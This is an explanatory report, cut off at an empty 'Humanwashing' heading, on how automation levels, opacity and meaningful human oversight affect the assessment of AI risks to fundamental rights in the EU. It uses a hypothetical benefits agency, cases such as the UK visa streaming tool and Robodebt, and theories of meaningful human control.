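# Automation, Opacity and Human Control in Assessing AI Risks to Fundamental Rights

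## Automated decisions, fundamental rights and how risk is assessed

Risk assessment for artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what harm a system could do and how likely that harm is, usually before the system is in use. In the European Union, the assessment has to cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety, because public authorities and companies now use AI in decisions about welfare benefits, jobs, asylum claims and police investigations. The risk to someone's rights depends first on the system's purpose and the people it affects. It may also depend on how much of the decision is automated, whether a person can correct the result, and whether anyone can see the reasons for it. A system is opaque when the people who need those reasons cannot see or understand them.

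Assessing AI's risks to fundamental rights is a new practice. The EU's main law on the subject, the AI Act, dates from 2024. Soon after it was adopted, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with experts and with organisations that develop or use AI in sensitive areas. According to FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), none of the developers or users had a structured way of assessing risks to fundamental rights. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults and legal or business risk.

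### Rights and interferences

CEN and CENELEC (2026), in their draft standard *AI Risk Management*, define a fundamental right as a basic right or freedom that every human being holds, whatever their birth, religion, age, sex or other status. The two European standards bodies wrote the draft to support the AI Act and have not yet adopted it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes human dignity, the protection of personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, good administration and an effective remedy in court. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, and no government may limit them, even in an emergency. Most rights are qualified, meaning that the law permits some interference with them.

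An interference with a right is anything that impairs the protection the right provides, whether or not anyone suffers damage. An official who reads a person's file without permission interferes with that person's privacy even if it has no further consequences, and covert surveillance is an interference even if its target never finds out.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012) allows some interferences with rights. The interference must be provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve a public interest that the EU recognises or protect the rights of others. A benefits agency that stops a claimant's payments during a fraud investigation may well meet these conditions if a statute gives it the power. If it cuts off a household's only income for months on thin evidence, a court could find the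 measure disproportionate and therefore a violation of the claimant's rights.

### How a machine comes to score people

Machine learning is a family of methods for deriving a program's rules from data instead of writing them by hand. To build a fraud model, developers might take several years of past claims, each marked as honest or fraudulent, and run a training procedure that finds which combinations of features were associated with fraud. The resulting model scores new claims.

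Deep learning is the kind of machine learning behind most current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that data passes through layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on neurons, and each layer turns its input into a more abstract representation. Every connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. The finished model therefore stores what it has learned in a great many numbers, none of which has to match a reason that a caseworker would recognise.

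Many scoring systems are far simpler. Logistic regression, a statistical method much older than deep learning, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If there are few enough features, an official can read the weights on a single page. But a readable model can still treat people unfairly, which is why FRA argues that the AI Act should cover simple systems too.

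Any model, simple or complex, can affect more people than a single official can. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that one set of decision rules can govern everyone the system processes, so even a small bias or error may affect a large part of the population.

### A benefits agency with three designs

Suppose an agency that pays housing and income support has a model that scores claims for suspected fraud. The agency could use the model in any of three ways.

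- Design A: the model suspends payment itself whenever a score passes a set limit.
- Design B: the model proposes a suspension, and an officer confirms each one before payment stops.
- Design C: an officer reads the claim and decides first. The model then flags decisions that look unusual, so that someone can take a second look.

The purpose, the claimants and the agency's legal powers are the same in every design, but the designs differ in how a mistake can stop a payment. Under design A, a wrong score stops the payment without anyone reviewing it. Under design B, a wrong score stops the payment only if an officer lets it stand. Under design C, a wrong score cannot stop a payment by itself, but an officer's own mistake can, and the model might not catch it.

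Opacity is separate from automation. Any of the agency's designs, from one that acts alone to one that only prompts a second look, could run on a short list of readable weights or on a deep network that nobody at the agency can interpret.

### Risk as probability and severity

In the European Commission's text of Article 3 of the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The formula comes from product safety, where the harm might be a burn or a broken bone. *AI Risk Management* adapts it by counting any interference with a fundamental right as harm, and notes that severity does not have to be a number. It also notes that the probability of harm includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting it. Human control therefore lowers the risk when an officer actually stops wrongful suspensions, but very little when the officer could do so only in theory.

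The obvious way to combine the two parts is to multiply them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write this "expected risk" as a sum over every event E that might happen, where P(E) is the probability of the event and s(E) its severity:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

They then show how much the formula leaves open, starting with what counts as an event. Suppose the agency's model wrongly suspends one claim in every thousand. The probability of harm for a single claim is 0.1 per cent. If the agency handles 50,000 claims a year, it should expect about 50 wrongful suspensions, and at least one is almost certain. Both descriptions are correct, and an agency that wants a low rating will prefer the per-claim figure.

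Probability is also hard to measure, and missing data can make a system look safe. In one common statistical approach, an event that never appears in the records has an estimated probability of zero. An agency that never checked afterwards whether its suspended claimants were honest would therefore estimate a zero probability of wrongful suspension. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of probability gives the most convenient result. They recommend making estimates under several interpretations, which seems the minimum an assessor should do when the organisation being assessed also supplies the figures.

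Multiplying likelihood by severity can also give a catastrophic but very rare harm the same score as a trivial but frequent one. A regulator may reasonably refuse to treat the two alike.

### Can a right be a quantity?

Some lawyers object to assessing risks to fundamental rights at all, because in their view an authority either respects a right or violates it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt took this position at a conference in Utrecht. According to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach*, she reminded the audience that the EU's Court of Justice looks for violations, and that nobody has to prove harm to establish one.

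The objection has merit. A claimant whose payments resume after two days, with interest, loses almost no money. But if the model selected her because of her nationality, she has still suffered discrimination, and an assessor who counts only losses will miss it. Malgieri and Santos (2025) point out in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* that harm-based methods work best for financial loss and for physical or psychological injury, and tend to leave out privacy, free expression and damage to groups.

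They do see merit in counting harm. It is more predictable, since an assessor can list known kinds of damage and estimate how likely each one is. A strict yes-or-no test gives little help to someone who has to act before anything has happened. EU law requires organisations to judge the likelihood and severity of risks to rights in advance, and an agency that can only classify a right as "violated" or "not violated" cannot determine which of two lawful-looking designs needs more care.

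Malgieri and Santos address this problem by separating violations from interferences. A violation either occurs or doesn't, while interferences vary in severity. In their privacy example, staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming the stranger there is worse, filming them through their living room window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is among the most serious interferences. Judges already reason this way. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on the retention of communications data, the Court of Justice held that a state must measure how serious an interference is and check that its public aim is correspondingly important. Malgieri and Santos also propose parameters for judging severity, which belong with the scoring methods used in impact assessments.

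The severity of an effect on fundamental rights does not have to be expressed in money. When the European Commission prepared the AI Act, it concluded that it could not quantify such effects, at least in money. Courts sometimes do. In *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's judges ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent to a third country, but few people would say that the right to data protection is worth 400 euros. Gasiola and colleagues think a ranking is enough. An assessor can judge that one interference is worse than another without saying by how much, just as a court does when it puts someone's privacy above a company's commercial freedom.

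They also read the AI Act as putting severity first. An assessor would start with how badly a system could interfere with rights, and consider probability only if that interference could be serious. Their best evidence is the Act's list of banned practices. With some exceptions, the Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, without any calculation of how often harm would follow. That ban would be hard to explain if the Act judged risk purely by expected harm.

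Assessing these risks still requires value judgements. Orwat and colleagues argue that rights such as dignity and equal treatment can be interpreted in several ways, so anyone who measures a risk to them has already chosen an interpretation. Someone must also decide how to add up different interferences and how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, companies and standards bodies make many of these political choices. *AI Risk Management* illustrates this by requiring developers to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the acceptable level.

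*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative alternative to scoring. The assessor describes concrete scenarios of use, works out which rights each scenario would advance or set back, and settles conflicts by proportionality. Every conclusion can be revised when new facts come in. This method is closer than scoring to how lawyers argue, although two assessors could follow it faithfully and still disagree.

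Much of the dispute does not affect a comparison of the agency's three designs. The same claimants stand to lose the same payments under each, so the comparison only requires judging whether wrongful interference is more likely or more serious under one design than another. Nobody has to convert privacy into money or weigh free speech against housing. The boundary view still applies in the extreme case where a use of AI destroys the essence of a right. Article 52(1) prohibits such a use, even if the probability is low or an attentive officer is involved.

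### Aggravating factors

An aggravating factor is a property of a system or its use that raises the assessed risk to rights when the purpose and the people affected stay the same. The nearest official term is "risk factor". *HUDERIA*, an assessment method from the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation, defines this as a characteristic of a system's context that makes adverse impacts on human rights, democracy or the rule of law more likely. That definition is broader because the context includes what the system is for. Keeping the purpose and people the same isolates the effect of the design, such as the effect of moving from design C to design A or replacing a readable model with an opaque one. Fraud detection may be riskier than sorting the post, but the difference could come from their purposes rather than from automation.

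Both changes are only possible, not certain. If officers under design B approve every proposed suspension without reading it, claimants are no safer than under design A. They may be worse off if the agency has dropped other checks because it trusts its officers.

A legal threshold determines whether a set of rules applies, whereas an aggravating factor raises or lowers an assessment by degrees. EU data protection law has special rules for decisions taken without meaningful human involvement, and the AI Act reserves its strictest requirements short of a ban for systems it classes as high-risk. The same fact can affect both whether a threshold is met and how serious the risk is. For example, an officer's involvement under design B might take a suspension outside the data protection rule yet hardly change the danger to the claimant. An agency that has avoided crossing a threshold has shown which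 rules apply to it, but the size of the risk still has to be assessed.

Safeguards are measures that an organisation adds to reduce a risk, such as a warning letter before payment stops, a fast appeal or regular tests for bias. *AI Risk Management* calls the risk that remains after these measures residual risk. High automation increases the risk that the agency starts with, while a missing safeguard, such as the lack of an appeal, leaves more of that risk in place. The agency can add an appeal without changing who or what makes the decision.

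Human review can be part of a system's design or a safeguard added to it. Under design B, the officer's confirmation is part of the design. If the agency ran design A and had an officer check a sample of suspensions each month, the check would be a safeguard. An assessor has to decide which it is and count it only once. Otherwise, design B gets a low starting risk because an officer is present, and then a further reduction because the same officer is also listed as a safeguard. This mistake would be easy to make, since FRA found that its interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as their answer to risks, with little evidence about which measures work.

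## Level of automation: how much of a decision the machine takes

The level of automation is how much of a decision process the machine performs, from gathering information to carrying out the decision. The benefits agency's designs A, B and C give the same model different shares of this work. Engineers have compared arrangements like these since the 1970s, at first for underwater vehicles and aircraft, and writers on AI law now draw on their scales of automation.

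### Automation, autonomy and adaptiveness

*Automation* (2003), design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. The system does not have to be sophisticated, since a ten-line script that stops payment to anyone whose form arrives late automates that decision as fully as a deep neural network could.

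Autonomy is the capacity to act without instruction. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) contrasts automated equipment, which follows rigid rules, with autonomous systems, which can work out several courses of action and choose one to reach a goal people have set. The late-form script is therefore highly automated but has no autonomy. An AI agent, which may take many actions between human checks, can be both highly automated and highly autonomous.

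Adaptiveness means changing after deployment. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions autonomy and adaptiveness, but a system that never changes after release can still qualify. A model that retrained itself every night could run under design A, B or C, and the officers checking it would face a slightly different model each day. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case on screening airline passengers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems that can change without human intervention. Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that the court did so because these systems give neither the reviewer nor the passenger enough certainty.

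### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. The version in common use comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and acts.
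2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person at all.

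Design B is at level 5 because payment stops only if an officer approves. Design A could be anywhere from level 7 to level 10, depending on what the system reports to officers after it has stopped a payment, but the claimant loses the money at any of these levels. If officers had 48 hours to cancel each suspension before it took effect, design A would drop to level 6. Design C fits the scale badly. The officer decides without help, which is level 1, but the scale doesn't cover a machine that checks a person's decision afterwards.

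MITRE's *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Definition of Automation* describes a shorter scale with five modes. In "decision support", the system suggests while the human decides and acts. In the next mode up, "consensual AI", the system decides and acts, and the human concurs. The agency would probably call design B decision support, in the usual sense of a system that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally decides. On MITRE's scale it looks more like consensual AI, where the system decides, although the officer clicks the same button under either description.

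### Four stages of a decision

Parasuraman and colleagues divide a decision into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level of automation for each.

If the agency's software collects tax, housing and bank records by itself and the model turns them into a score, acquisition and analysis are highly automated under design B, even though the officer has to approve the choice. The payment system then carries out the approved choice automatically.

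Reducing automation at the third stage doesn't correct a mistake made at the first. Suppose the agency now drops the score and leaves every choice to its officers, but still gives them a one-page summary of the records that the software found. If the software has matched a claimant to someone else's bank account, the officer will decide on false facts, and may have no way of noticing unless the original records are available too.

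Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. Under design B, an officer who used to investigate claims now checks a machine's proposals.

In a reply to David Kaber, who also works on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning question the levels' predictive value and dispute that they help people design or run highly automated systems. If they are right, an assessor can still use a level to describe how staff and the machine divide the work at the agency, but should not infer from it how many wrongful suspensions to expect.

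### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often describe human involvement in terms of a "loop". Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes for AI in critical infrastructure:

- Human out of the loop: the system runs without routine human involvement, as when software balances the load on a power grid within milliseconds.
- Human on the loop: the system runs by itself, but a supervisor can interrupt or override it.
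- Human in the loop: the system cannot proceed until a person approves.
- Human in command: people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the system must hand over to them.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose to define such terms by how a person's involvement affects the decision. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without it, and corrective if the process produces a decision by default that the person can prevent, change or override. They compare the person to a gate in the first case and a switch in the second.

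The two designs differ in what happens when the officer is off sick. Under design B, proposed suspensions pile up and claimants keep getting paid, while under design A with a 48-hour veto, the payments stop. The designs are only one step apart on the ten-level scale, at levels 5 and 6, but for claimants at an understaffed agency this may be the most important step.

Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that the person thinks about the decision. An officer who approves every suspension unread still has a constitutive role, because the system cannot proceed without that approval. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person who is able to intervene may protect people better than one whose approval is required but who rubber-stamps every decision.

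The timing of a correction also matters. Synchronous correction can stop a result before it takes effect, even if the reviewer works through a batch at the end of the day. Asynchronous correction comes later and changes how the system treats future cases. If an officer checks a sample of design A's suspensions each month, the agency may lower its error rate, but the claimants in the sample have already missed a payment. In anticipatory correction, people set limits in advance and revise them as they see how the system behaves.

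Baum and Laux also ask whether a person forms a judgement independently of the system or through it. A judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the case file could reach the same view without the score, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality display could not judge where they are without it. Design C gives the officer some independence, because the officer decides before the model produces any output.

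All these labels, including "human in the loop", depend on which decision is meant. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs its driver's approval to change lanes, so the driver's role in that decision is constitutive. The car reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver's role there is corrective. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, although the driver may be able to adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand.

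### What officials do with the output

Palmiotto classifies automated public decisions by what the machine's output is used for. The taxonomy builds on research by Derya Ozkul, who mapped the technology in European migration and asylum systems and found some human involvement in most cases. It has four categories, derived from four questions: whether the outcome is a decision about an individual, what part a human plays in that outcome, what the human does with the machine's output, and which fundamental rights are at stake.

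A solely automated decision is one taken without meaningful human involvement. Such decisions raise questions about the rights to be heard and to receive a reasoned decision. In the visa, residence and citizenship systems that Palmiotto examined, only favourable decisions were solely automated.

Automated triage sorts cases and determines who handles them. The UK used it for the EU Settlement Scheme, which let European residents apply to stay after Brexit and had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023. The software sent more complex cases to more senior officers. The European Commission regards such systems as low-risk because an official who receives an unsuitable case can pass it on. Palmiotto counters that a hospital patient wrongly coded green instead of red may wait dangerously long. The Commission's view seems right for software that only matches cases to officials'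 skills, but much weaker where the category affects how long people wait or how officials treat them. In those cases, triage can become discriminatory.

In automated suspicion, a system singles people out for investigation. Since 2019, a Home Office system for detecting sham marriages has given couples who plan to marry a green or red rating. A red rating can lead to interviews and home visits, or delay the wedding by up to 70 days. Officials order these steps, but the rating is their reason for doing so. The Home Office calls this triage too, and Palmiotto thinks the word draws attention away from the intrusion into private life. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice required that a human individually re-examine any positive result before the authorities take a measure that harms the person concerned.

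Automated evidence helps prove a fact. Canada's refugee authority withdrew the status of two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding that they were Kenyan, not Somali. Its main evidence was a photo comparison made with facial recognition software. A court later found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair. In Germany, the immigration authority puts a dialect estimate in an asylum seeker's file, such as 60 per cent Levantine Arabic and 20 per cent Gulf Arabic. The main concern is the right to a fair trial, because people facing such evidence need to be able to see and challenge it.

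One output can belong to several categories. The sham-marriage rating starts as suspicion, but it becomes evidence if a caseworker consults it when the couple later apply for permanent residence.

### The UK visa streaming tool

Between 2015 and 2020, the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that assigned visa applicants one of three risk levels, based partly on their nationality. Officers gave more scrutiny to applications rated as higher risk. When the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) and the legal non-profit Foxglove challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

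JCWI made three main arguments, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from JCWI's barristers. It argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination, that the tool encouraged confirmation bias in officials, and that there was a feedback loop in which applicants from "suspect" countries were refused more often and the refusals then justified keeping those countries on the list.

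The loop can work even if no officer defers to the rating. Suppose that 10 per cent of applications from each of two countries have a valid ground for refusal. Officers check the first country's applicants lightly and find 50 per cent of these grounds, but they check the second country's applicants heavily and find 90 per cent. They then refuse 5 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second. Although every refusal is correct, the records make the second country look almost twice as risky.

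The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, pending a redesign. It did so before the hearing (Foxglove, *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*), so no court ruled on the claims. The ministry said it did not accept JCWI's allegations (Euronews, *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). The full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

The Home Office's description could have been accurate for the final decision on each visa, which an officer made and which would therefore sit near the bottom of the ten-level scale. But the tool also determined how closely an officer would examine each application, and it did much more than assist with that decision. Palmiotto lists the tool under triage, although extra scrutiny based on a risk rating also fits the description of automated suspicion.

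### Files that nobody opens

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) studies decisions with several stages, some manual and some automated, which it calls multi-stage profiling. This includes systems in which an automated profile sets the path a case will follow. One difficulty it identifies is selective automation, in which a process can have adequate human input in general but none for some of the people in it.

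Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for a job. A filter rejects 900, and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining 100 files. This is level 3 from the recruiter's position, because the computer has narrowed the options, but the machine made the whole decision about each of the 900 rejected applicants. If the recruiter may open the rejected files, they count as a possible corrector, but nothing prompts anyone to look. Showing a score beside all 1,000 files would leave far more of the decision to the recruiter. Binns and Veale treat such a score as decision support, one source of information among others.

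Design B also filters claims, since officers see only those the model flags for suspension. The filter does not harm the claimants the model passes over, because they keep their money. If the agency used the same design to select people for emergency grants, those passed over would lose out.

### The three designs compared

| Scale | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | 7 to 10, or 6 with a veto period | 5 | 1, with no level for the later check |
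| MITRE's five modes | Full automation, or monitored AI with a veto | Consensual AI | No automation at first, then no matching mode |
| Four stages | The machine analyses, chooses and acts | The machine analyses, proposes and acts once an officer approves | The officer analyses and chooses, then the machine analyses the choice |
| Loop | Out of the loop, or on it with a veto | In the loop | In the loop |
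| Baum and Laux | Nobody, or a corrective officer | A constitutive officer | A constitutive officer and a corrective second reviewer |
| Palmiotto | Solely automated decision | Suspicion, and evidence if the officer relies on the score | Triage of decisions for a second look |

The table leaves out how the agency gathers its information, which could be equally automated under all three designs. Someone who knew only that design B scored 5 would not know how automated that step is or whether officers can see the original records.

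Design C would rank lowest on almost any single scale of automation. But if the agency sets the model to flag only decisions to keep paying, the second look can only take money away from claimants, never restore it. None of these scales records the direction in which the machine influences decisions.

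## What makes human control meaningful

Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can intervene in its operation or change its results. The officer who confirms suspensions under design B fits that description even if she approves all of them without reading them. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators therefore speak of *meaningful* human control. Roughly, they mean that human influence over a result is informed, can change the result and can be traced to a responsible person. Their disagreements about the details matter to any agency that wants a lower risk rating because it employs an officer.

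### From weapons to welfare

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. By 2013 the UK government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. The British campaign group Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), objected that the promise was too vague, because even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human setting some limits on its mission. It called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The operator would have to have adequate information about the target and the likely effects, take a positive action to start the attack, and be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

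Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter version could refer to control over a whole weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The same ambiguity arises at the benefits agency. A director who can switch off the fraud model has control over the system, but only someone who looks at a claim before its payments are suspended has control over that suspension.

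UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential philosophical account. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man who cannot step outside to help someone, though he knows he should, fails the first condition, and a brainwashed woman fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a larger process made up of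 machines, staff and procedures.

Their version of the first condition is tracking: the system has to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Applied to design B, it gives two conditionals:

- If there were good reason to suspend a claim, payment would stop.
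- If there were no good reason, payment would continue.

A system can produce good results for a while and still fail this test. In one of their examples, a classifier separates photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it does so by detecting snow in the background, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. The agency's model might similarly have learned to associate frequent house moves with fraud. A claimant who has moved three times to escape a violent partner would then lose her payments, unless the officer noticed the error. No real system passes the test every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability.

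Tracking applies to the whole arrangement, and the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. Design A could therefore satisfy the tracking condition in principle, even with no officer. Changing a system's surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and the agency could likewise avoid using its model on claims with complicated income records.

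The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how it might affect others. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Suppose the model's developers know that it works badly for self-employed claimants but assume the agency will allow for this. The agency's head of fraud accepts responsibility for the model but believes it works equally well for everyone. Tracing fails because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

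Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, which is why the commander is culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful control necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system.

The conditions are also hard to turn into a specification. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on system development, notes that nobody had yet described the general properties a system would need to meet these conditions in different settings.

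### Conditions for the person who oversees

An agency manager may find it easier to start with the officer than with the whole arrangement. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has all of the following:

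- Causal power: the person can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can work so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
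- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. They find most of their conditions in Article 14 of the AI Act, although fitting intentions have little direct equivalent there.

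The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality or symbolic gesture. Oversight is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more reliable.

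These definitions overlap a good deal, because an officer who improves decisions will in most cases also improve outcomes. But if an officer correctly cancelled a suspension and the payment software failed to process the cancellation, the decision would be better and the claimant would still have no money.

The EDPS also adopts a version of the conditions from Sterz and colleagues, but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. It adds that they cannot exercise agency if they fear their employer's reaction.

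### Three officers under design B

*Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) examines what options, data and time reviewers have, and what liability they carry. Three hypothetical officers show why each matters. All work under design B and have formal authority to reject a suspension.

**The hurried officer** has 30 seconds for each file, or about 840 files in a seven-hour day. She has causal power, since she can reject a suspension with one click. Her epistemic access depends on the mistake, since she has time to see that the model has confused two people with different dates of birth, but not to read a tenancy history. Her self-control probably weakens as the day goes on.

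The tracking condition fails for any claimant whose explanation is on page 12 of the file, because the decision would be the same if that page were blank. The tracing condition may still be met, but responsibility would trace to the manager who set the reviewer's time limit rather than to the reviewer.

On a literal reading of the EDPS's definitions, her oversight is meaningful if she catches the mistaken identities and makes few errors of her own, because she then improves the agency's decisions. The EDPS presumably wouldn't want that reading, since it tells organisations to allow enough time for review and criticises the conditions of social media moderators who have to judge harmful content within seconds.

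**The uninformed officer** has an hour per file but sees only a score of 87 out of 100, with no reasons. She fails Article 36's information requirement, which includes knowing why the system has suggested a particular target. Sterz and colleagues' account is less strict. If she has the original records, she can investigate the claim from scratch and may know enough to decide it well without understanding the score. If the model relied on bank data that she cannot see, she cannot tell whether a flag is justified.

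The same distinction determines whether tracking succeeds. Tracing doesn't require her to understand the score, as long as someone else responsible for the system knows what it can and cannot do. That person could learn a lot from careful testing, even if nobody can interpret the model's internal workings. If nobody at the agency or the developer has done such testing, tracing fails, no matter how carefully she reads.

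**The penalised officer** has time, records and reasons, but every override counts against her in her annual review. Real agencies have created similar pressures. The EDPS describes a Polish system, used from 2014 to 2019, that sorted job seekers into three categories to decide how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data, performance targets prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Many employees processed the notices without proper review.

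Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and the penalised officer's override seems to be a real option. She also knows enough to use it. But she may lack fitting intentions, because protecting claimants conflicts with protecting her career. Sterz and colleagues note that staff who have to file a report after each override may accept a bad output.

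If she still has self-control, their formula has the uncomfortable consequence of making her morally responsible for the wrongful suspensions she lets through, even though her oversight is ineffective. The EDPS's condition of agency seems to identify the problem better. Removing the penalty would probably fix the problem, but a course on professional ethics probably wouldn't.

It is less certain whether the arrangement meets the tracking condition. It responds to human reasons, but they are the managers' reasons for keeping overrides down, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter version, in which a system has to track reasons that justify an action, rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. On that version, the penalised officer's agency has lost meaningful control of its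 suspensions. The penalty itself is easy to trace to the managers who introduced it.

### Moral crumple zones

When a suspension turns out to be wrongful, the officer's name will be on the file. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people with limited control over an automated system can end up with most of the blame for its failures. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, they protect the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone intended this.

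One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

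Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. She criticizes the coverage for drawing attention away from the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

The same can happen when an operator is clearly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. The EDPS notes that US investigators criticised Uber as well, because its system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention.

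The hurried officer is an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing must end with someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Her approval can look like tracing because it gives the agency someone to name if a claimant complains, but it doesn't prove that she understood either. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she isn't morally responsible for a mistake she had no chance to discover.

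People in her position may feel this themselves. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those with a meaningful choice. An agency could therefore end up with nobody who feels responsible, since the officer couldn't act and her managers had her signature.

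### Humanwashing

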